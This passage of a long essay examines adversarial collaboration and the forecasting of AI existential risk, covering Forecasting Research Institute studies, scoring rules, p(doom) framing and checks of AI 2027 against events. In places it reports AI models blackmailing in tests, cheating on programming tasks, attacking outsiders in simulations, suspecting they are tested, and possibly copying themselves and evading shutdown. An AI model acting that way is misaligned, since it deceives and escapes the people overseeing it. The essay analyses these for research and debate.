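2. They design a first study together. Each side says what result would change its mind, at least to some extent, and how it would interpret an unwelcome one. The arbiter writes this down.
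3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication.
4. They accept in advance that the first study won't settle the matter. Each side may propose another experiment after seeing the results.
5. They publish one article together. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one side if the other pulls out.
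7. They work to agreed deadlines, because delays lead to quarrels.
8. The arbiter has the deciding vote on where to publish.

The second step does the most to prevent excuses. Someone who expects a new AI model to deceive its makers would have to say before a test what good behaviour would mean. If they say it would mean the model had recognised the test, their opponent can object that no result would count against the claim, and the two can look for a better test.

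Researchers used the method before it was called adversarial collaboration. An *Erratum* (2001) published a few months later acknowledged that Edwin Locke had already worked in a similar way with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham and Erez had got conflicting results on whether people try harder to reach a goal if they help to set it. In joint experiments published in 1988, they traced most of the conflict to their instructions. When Latham assigned people a goal, he explained the reasons for it, while Erez just told them what it was. Opponents can hope for similar success when their disagreement comes from a hidden difference in procedure.

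### Results in other fields

Disputes about whole theories have been harder to settle. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium, a group of researchers, reported a test of two theories of consciousness in *Nature*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another. Supporters of this theory locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain.

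Supporters of workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed on conflicting predictions to test, and the consortium measured the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, which mostly didn't happen. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, which the researchers didn't find. Each theory also got some predictions right, and neither side gave up its theory. This was still progress because each side now has a specific failure to explain.

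*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, describes one reason such tests may not be decisive. To find an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction, researchers may have to test predictions that aren't central to the theories. A theory's supporters can then abandon that prediction and keep the rest of the theory.

Opponents may also agree on the data and disagree about whether an effect is big enough to matter. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) took up an old argument about whether conservatives are more rigid thinkers than liberals. Of the 44 ways of measuring rigidity they listed, the only one that satisfied everybody was how far people change their minds when they see evidence. In two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political claims, read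 evidence for the claims and rated them again. The opponents had chosen the claims in balanced pairs, such as that Republicans are less tolerant of other ethnic groups and that Democrats are less tolerant of other political views.

The differences were tiny. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who were one standard deviation more conservative moved at most about 1 point less towards the evidence, and people who were one standard deviation more extreme, in either direction, moved 1 to 1.5 points less. Bowes and colleagues write that some scholars will see support for the view that conservatives are more rigid, because the differences mostly pointed that way, while others will see support for equal rigidity on both sides, because the differences were so small. Both sides could keep their theories because they had deliberately not agreed beforehand how large a difference would matter. Still,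 the results give good reason to doubt that conservatives are far more rigid than liberals, or the reverse.

Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often report a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Kahneman came to a gloomier view, and his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* opens with the remark that "people don't change their minds".

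AI may make the design stage easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a dispute over whether members of minorities stand out so much that people overestimate how many there are. A language model can suggest dozens of experiments in a few minutes, and opponents may find it easier to accept a proposal that didn't come from the other side. They still have to agree on what each result would mean. A model trained on published papers may also favour the side that has published more.

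### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it in April and May 2023. *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in a forecasting tournament the year before. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

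The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of living people wouldn't count.

Participants argued on an online forum, and sceptics could question AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the main question.

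| | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Changes | 5 raised, 4 lowered, 1 corrected a typing error | 6 lowered, none raised |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six who did so cited regulation or people taking the risk more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and public alarm grew while the project was running. Only one of the six clearly credited the project's discussions, and that person had become more inclined to think that AI would take over without immediately killing everyone. This lowered the estimate under the project's definition, but it is little reason to worry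 less about AI.

Many readers of the earlier tournament had suspected that the two sides didn't understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this, because each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's beliefs left out one of that group's arguments, that human survival requires many things to go right. Someone can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why it is persuasive, so good summaries don't rule out a deeper misunderstanding.

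### What a crux is worth

A good crux has to be reasonably likely to change someone's mind. Suppose a person puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. They would raise their risk estimate to 30% if it happened and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% is 10%. On average, finding out would move the estimate by 8 percentage points (20% of 20 points plus 80% of 5 points).

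Rosenberg and colleagues use a different measure, which they call the value of information. It gives more weight to changes near zero, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. If c is the probability of the event, p is the current estimate, and p₁ and p₂ are the estimates if the event does and doesn't happen, then:

value = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₂, p)

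D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is the expected improvement in the person's logarithmic score, a measure of accuracy based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 10, the example works out as follows:

| | Probability | New estimate | Change in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 30% | 20 | 0.067 |
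| It doesn't happen | 80% | 5% | 5 | 0.007 |
| Average | | 10% | 8 | 0.019 |

The value of this crux is 0.019. To make such figures easier to interpret, Rosenberg and colleagues compare them with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts its probability at 10%, certainty has a value of 0.141, so the crux is worth about 14% as much. The share is 44% when measured by the average change in the person's estimate, which is 8 percentage points for the crux and 18 for certainty. A claim that a crux is worth 5% or 10% as much as certainty therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

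Some events that seem important would not change a forecaster's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a collection of the project's data and code, gives the example of a sceptic called Eve, whose estimate was 3%. She gave a 15% chance to large and deadly cyberattacks that rely on AI, but her estimate would still be 3% if they happened.

### The cruxes they found

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. They spent about ten minutes each on 33 questions and about an hour each on four. The table gives group medians for six of the questions, all with a deadline of 2030. "New estimate" is the risk of catastrophe if the answer is yes. The starting medians were 25% and 0.1%.

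| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: new estimate | Sceptical: chance of yes | Sceptical: new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Will three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
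| Will two major powers fight a declared war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Will AI solve novel mathematics problems? | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| Will American economic growth average at least 4% a year? | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

Each group's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Relying on those people could be deference, but it could also be reasonable, because if people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something important. The sceptics didn't extend the same trust to safety researchers.

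AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Both groups had thought AI would probably not solve even novel problems until after 2030, and both had said that being wrong about this would barely change their view of the risk. A person can therefore be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still see little reason to change their view of extinction risk.

The question about copying and evading shutdown did most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

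| | Chance of yes | Estimate now | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.2% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake's worry would hardly increase. A "no" is more likely and would bring them closer. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two people's probabilities of a "yes" into one of about 22%. Weighting the two outcomes by that probability gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, roughly 1 point less than now. By their logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%.

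Even this small reduction depends on whose probability we use. The average gap stays at 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. People with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to lower their estimate on average, because if they did, they should lower it now. So Blake can expect the evidence to move Yael towards him on average, but Yael can't.

The answers to other questions would widen the disagreement. Both groups think it likely that the named safety researchers won't halve their estimates by 2030. If they don't, concerned participants will become somewhat more worried and most sceptics won't change their views. Participants also disagreed about how to interpret some evidence, such as a year of at least 15% growth in the world economy before 2070. Ten said this would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would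 make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

These answers may not be reliable. One question was about two disasters caused by AI within three years of each other, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. When asked again and given about an hour, concerned participants answered 17%, which was below their starting estimate. They also expected new AI policies to barely change their estimates, but several lowered them that spring because governments had begun to take an interest.

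### Why views barely moved

The sceptics' median starting probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.1% and the concerned participants' was 25%, a difference of a factor of about 330 in odds. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Suppose both groups then saw evidence that was ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The sceptical median would rise to 1% and the concerned median to 77%. The gap in percentage points would triple even though both groups had responded correctly to the evidence.

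*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people with identical priors must end up with the same probability once each one's probability and rationality are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't rule out the participants' lasting disagreement, because they plainly didn't have identical priors and many of them didn't trust the other group's reasoning. It does raise the awkward question of why anyone should trust their own starting point more than an equally careful opponent's.

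Timing was another obstacle, because someone who expects the danger to come centuries from now won't learn much about it by 2030. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But when asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups' forecasts were also much closer for a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or widespread misery. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

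The groups also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years would go extinct, while the concerned thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would keep control of something cleverer than they are. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned use long theoretical arguments because they are predicting a break with the past, not because they like such arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with a strong forecasting record is a bad sign. That is a fair reason for the concerned to lower their confidence, but superforecasters earned their record mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, so their record is weaker evidence about 2100.

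Finally, people on both sides may have been defending their positions. The second reader thought this applied mainly to the concerned, who would be among the most important people in history if they were right. Superforecasters, in this reader's view, would lose little by moving to 2% or 3%. But the sceptics had put their low estimates on record in the tournament, and nine of them had a reputation for good judgement to protect.

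The project's results don't distinguish between these explanations, because an honest person with a low prior and a stubborn one would both have stayed near 0.1%. The results also don't show how much the discussions affected people's estimates. The project had no comparison group that followed the news and made forecasts for eight weeks without talking to the other side, and such a group might also have lowered its estimates after GPT-4. The organisers picked people who already disagreed strongly, so the results are weak evidence about undecided readers. Running the same eight weeks on a question that would be answered within a year would help show whether the people who refused to change their estimates were usually right.

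### A joint statement

In November 2025, *AI 2027* and a rival essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, led to a less ambitious collaboration. The rival essay, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions take a long time to adopt new technology. The two sides published a list in the magazine *Asterisk* of points they agreed on.

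They agreed, for example, that nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the aims its makers intend, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they build. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could match humans at nearly everything, and that AI that strong wouldn't be normal if it arrived soon. The last point shows that much of their dispute is about when strong AI will arrive and how quickly people will adopt it. The 2023 project found something similar about timing.

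The statement is more useful to a government than the 2023 project's probabilities, because an official can act on a shared recommendation without deciding who is right about 2100. It is weaker evidence about how far apart the two sides are, because neither side had to say what would change its mind and they chose which points to include. A long list might mean that they nearly agree or that they left out the hard questions.

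### Debating to win

A competitive debate gives each side a reason to hide its doubts. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the claim that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The audience voted before and after. Support for the claim fell from 67% to about 64%. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

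The motion made the vote hard to interpret, because someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably vote either way, depending on how large a risk must be to count as a threat. An adversarial collaboration would have had to settle that threshold before anyone voted. A debater who admitted that some finding would change their mind would have given opponents a line to quote, whereas the 2023 project asked its participants to look for such findings. Steven Pinker had similar worries about public debates when he declined one with Scott Alexander.

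A debate can reach thousands of people in an evening and let them hear each side answer the other directly. But a net fall of 3 points could mean that 3% of the audience changed their minds, or that 20% moved one way and 17% the other. Publishing how many people switched in each direction would show which happened, and asking them again a month later would show whether the change lasted.

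## Probabilities, predictions and their records

The adversarial collaboration on AI risk could measure how little its participants changed their views because each had written down a probability. A stated probability also lets other people compare two views, weigh a risk against costs, and later check the forecast against events, though it can make a guess sound like a measurement.

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain draws on many similar days, and anyone can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days with that forecast. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 30% has no similar cases to count. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) examined what people have used instead, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, and argued that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of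 it. They also argued that governments shouldn't base policy on such probabilities. But an official who calls a risk "remote" and does nothing has also estimated it, in a form that nobody can check.

A reader can ask forecasters what would make them double or halve their probability estimate. If they can answer, the estimate summarises reasons that others can examine. A forecaster who would have been just as happy with 5% as with 15% is saying only that the outcome is possible, and the number makes that claim sound more authoritative.

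Extreme probabilities need a further check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is right. The whole risk is:

P(argument is sound) × risk if it is sound + P(argument is flawed) × risk if it is flawed

David Thorstad, one of the reviewers of Joseph Carlsmith's report, put the risk at 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is seriously flawed, and the risk in that case would be 1%, that possibility alone contributes 0.01%, which is 500 times his figure. He may already have allowed for such a flaw, so the calculation doesn't refute him. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case would be 10%, the overall risk is about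 81%.

### What p(doom) asks

People often quote a p(doom) without giving a date, defining doom, or saying whether they assume companies will carry on as they are. One person's 10% may be the chance of extinction by 2100, while another's is the chance of a permanent loss of control at any time if nobody slows down. Comparing their numbers may not show how much they agree.

People also give different answers to questions that ask for the same thing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked for some forecasts as a year, such as when an event would be 50% likely to have happened, and others as a probability, such as the chance of the event within 25 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers for every forecast in the survey. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for AI to match humans at all tasks,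 but 2116 for it to be able to automate all human labour.

The largest known effect comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates, who first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw ten example probabilities and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

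| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The lower figures aren't necessarily what people really think. Many people rarely use percentages below 1%, so "2%" may just have meant "very unlikely", but a list that includes one-in-a-million events also encourages people to give odds in the millions. The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more. They could find out by showing some people the same examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and asking others for "1 in X" answers after showing them only common events.

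An employee of the institute expected experts to be less affected, because most had already thought about their answers. This is plausible but untested, and even a thousandfold drop would change how alarming the experts' estimates look. Until someone tests it, we can learn very little about how afraid the public is from a poll in which they give AI a 2% chance of ending humanity. People can check their own figure by comparing it with a more familiar risk. Someone who says 2% is claiming that AI is 6,000 times as likely to cause human extinction this century as lightning is to kill a given person. They may want to reconsider the figure after seeing that comparison, or they may find that they mean it.

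### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking for more than one number. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the idea with a six-sided die. We have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

| Measure | Chance of a star | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, the strength of the evidence for it | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
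| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three sides we have seen has a star |
| Plausibility, what remains after removing the evidence against it | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly have no star |

The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides. The probability is 1/3 if the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones, and 5/12, or about 42%, if each hidden side has an even chance of a star. Someone who hears only the final figure can't tell which assumption produced it.

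Lohn divides an expert's opinion on AI catastrophe into evidence for it, evidence against it, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability of catastrophe is the evidence for it divided by the total evidence for and against. An expert with 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance would estimate 25%, and so would one with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. A government should treat these experts differently, because new evidence could easily change the second one's mind.

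Lohn also shows that sceptics who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and concerned people who put it at 25% could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe. Both groups could rate the evidence for it at 0.0005, while the sceptics rate the evidence against it at 0.4995 and the concerned rate it at only 0.0015. They would then disagree about how much reason there is to feel safe. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the two groups for these figures. Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that they did differ about the evidence for catastrophe.

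Single probabilities are worth keeping alongside ranges. Suppose a game costs $8 and pays $30 for a star. If the probability of a star is 1/3, the game is worth $10, so it makes sense to play. The game is worth $5 if we use Belief and $20 if we use Plausibility, so anyone who has only the range still has to pick a point in it before deciding. A range is also hard to score. If an expert gives a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, almost any outcome fits.

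Combining experts' opinions is also harder. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each opinion is ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule, if the rest is evidence against catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges this weakness and concedes that analysts have had more practice at giving accurate probabilities. The CSET brief therefore recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against. That seems right, because the extra answers indicate how far the probability might move and take almost no effort to collect.

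### How to score a forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a single yes-or-no question it is:

(probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
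| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A single score shows little about a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Over many questions, forecasters can expect the best average score if they report the probabilities they actually believe. If 10% of the events happen, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, where lower is better. Always saying 50% gives an average of 0.25, and always saying 0% gives 0.10.

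The difference between scores of 0.09 and 0.10 is small, and it almost disappears for rarer events. If events have a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% and one who says 0.1% both get an average score of about 0.01, and it would take around 2,000 questions to tell them apart reliably. Forecasts of human extinction concern a single event, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score them.

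Readers can learn more from milestones that would come earlier. Suppose people who expect AI to become dangerous soon gave a 60% chance that an AI system would run a research laboratory for a month without help by the end of 2027, while people who don't expect this gave 20%. If it happens, the odds shift 3 to 1 towards the first view, so a reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the first 75%. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift 2 to 1 the other way (80% against 40%), and the reader should give the first view 33%. If both sides had said 40%, neither result would help the reader choose between them. In the adversarial collaboration, the question about AI copying itself and evading shutdown did separate the groups.

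### Is the theory of doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues complain that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer no such milestones. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about superintelligent systems, and they compare it to theology. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easy it would be to make today's fluent models behave in a friendly way, and afterwards said their theory had always been compatible with this.

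Yudkowsky and Soares say that training produces friendly words whatever the model wants. If so, friendly chatbots hardly test their theory.

But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that blackmail in tests and cheating on programming tasks are just what their theory predicts. If this behaviour supports the theory, its absence would have counted against the theory. For example, if their theory made such incidents 90% likely and the critics' theory made them 60% likely, the incidents would multiply the odds in favour of their theory by 1.5, while no such incidents would have divided those odds by 4. This part of the theory is therefore testable. A supporter who would have explained the absence of incidents as successful concealment can't also cite the blackmail as evidence.

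One reply to the critics is that if today's models can't be used to test the claim that superhuman AI would turn on people, they can't support the opposite claim either. Barnett and colleagues rely on millions of harmless conversations, so they have to accept that the behaviour of weak models is evidence about strong ones. They then have to count the bad behaviour too, though they can fairly say that it is rare. A reader who decides that today's models are no evidence either way should keep their earlier estimate of the risk, which needn't be low.

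Another reply is that some dangers give little warning. Ice that has held a hundred children may still break under a car, and watching more children cross won't reveal this. This could explain why evidence of a danger is missing, but it isn't evidence of danger, since ice thick enough for a car would have held the children too. Someone worried about the car can drill a hole and measure the ice. Yudkowsky and Soares should likewise give their readers something that people can measure now and that would look different if they were wrong.

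One testable question is how a model behaves after its makers have corrected a fault, in tests it believes are real situations. Newer Anthropic models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did in simulated exercises, but they also wrote far more often that they might be in a test. People who trust correction should expect the improvement to hold when a model doesn't suspect a test, while people who fear concealment should expect much of it to vanish. Both sides could write down a percentage before anyone runs the experiment.

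### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of this kind, along with forecasts about 2100, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, who included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. It rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%.

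By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what happened in AI. The table's first three rows are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

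| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were less wrong on all four questions. On the Olympiad question, for example, the experts' forecast had a Brier score of 0.84, against 0.95 for the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view. That overstates the evidence, because all four results reflect a single surprise, that language models improved much faster than either group expected. A ratio of about 3 to 1 is more reasonable.

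The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions.

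Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, so a reader who wants a short-term forecast should prefer a group's median to any one member's opinion.

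The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about existential risk, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero.

Participants also had to predict one another's answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who did it worst. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who predicted others well probably understood their opponents' arguments best. That may be so, but people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusually high estimate would also have tended to predict the others badly, whether or not that estimate was right.

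### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* gave dates and figures that its writers have since checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities they could measure were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update put the figure at about 75% as of July. At 75% of the predicted pace, a development that the story placed in December 2026, 20 months after publication, would take about 27 months and arrive in summer 2027.

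The table also includes one comparison from Todd's (2026) review of 18 months of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October 2025 |
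| $38 billion a year for the top AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion, at Anthropic |

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they didn't choose the method that gave the best score. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a pace of 75% or 84%. Some scores also depend on which version of a prediction is used. The length of programming task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected version of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve on their website, which is the one most readers saw.

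By November, the research group METR had spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

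In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their own model's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance, for a Brier score of at least 0.92. They reported the failure prominently and looked for its causes. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

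The story is behind schedule on most of its measurable predictions but may be ahead on the one that matters most to its plot. That lead depends on a single estimate with a wide range. If the true acceleration is closer to 1.1, there is no lead, and the model didn't fail. Lifland and colleagues also used other evidence, but they name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates.

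*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next measurements on 20 November. In METR's original tests, the length of task the best models could complete had doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Training has made models better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

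AI did much worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs both checkable work and judgement, so the results support forecasts of rapid progress on the first but leave open whether AI can soon run the research by itself. A good milestone would be METR's staff finding any AI-designed test useful by the end of 2027, provided that people on each side give their probabilities now.

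### From short-term records to catastrophe

Todd concludes that over those 18 months nearly everyone except AI company leaders underestimated how fast AI would improve, and that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. But most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment.

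These records are a good reason to trust some people more than others about what AI will be able to do next year, but they are a much weaker guide to politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions. The technical predictions held up well, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture didn't. This matters for forecasting a catastrophe, which depends on how governments and companies respond as well as on what AI can do.

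Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI able to overpower humanity will exist by 2035, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 2% chance of catastrophe. Forecasters with an excellent record on AI capabilities then persuade the reader to raise the 20% to 60%, which raises the overall chance to 6%. If the same forecasters say that such AI would be 80% likely to lead to catastrophe, their record is little reason to replace the 10%, because nobody has yet been able to score that kind of prediction, so the reader has to examine their arguments instead.

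A good record can also be luck. If 100 people publish scenarios and each has a 5% chance of looking accurate by accident, about five will, and those five will get most of the attention. The same applies to a sceptic who became known for correctly predicting that one AI product would disappoint.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' view by less than 1.1 to 1.
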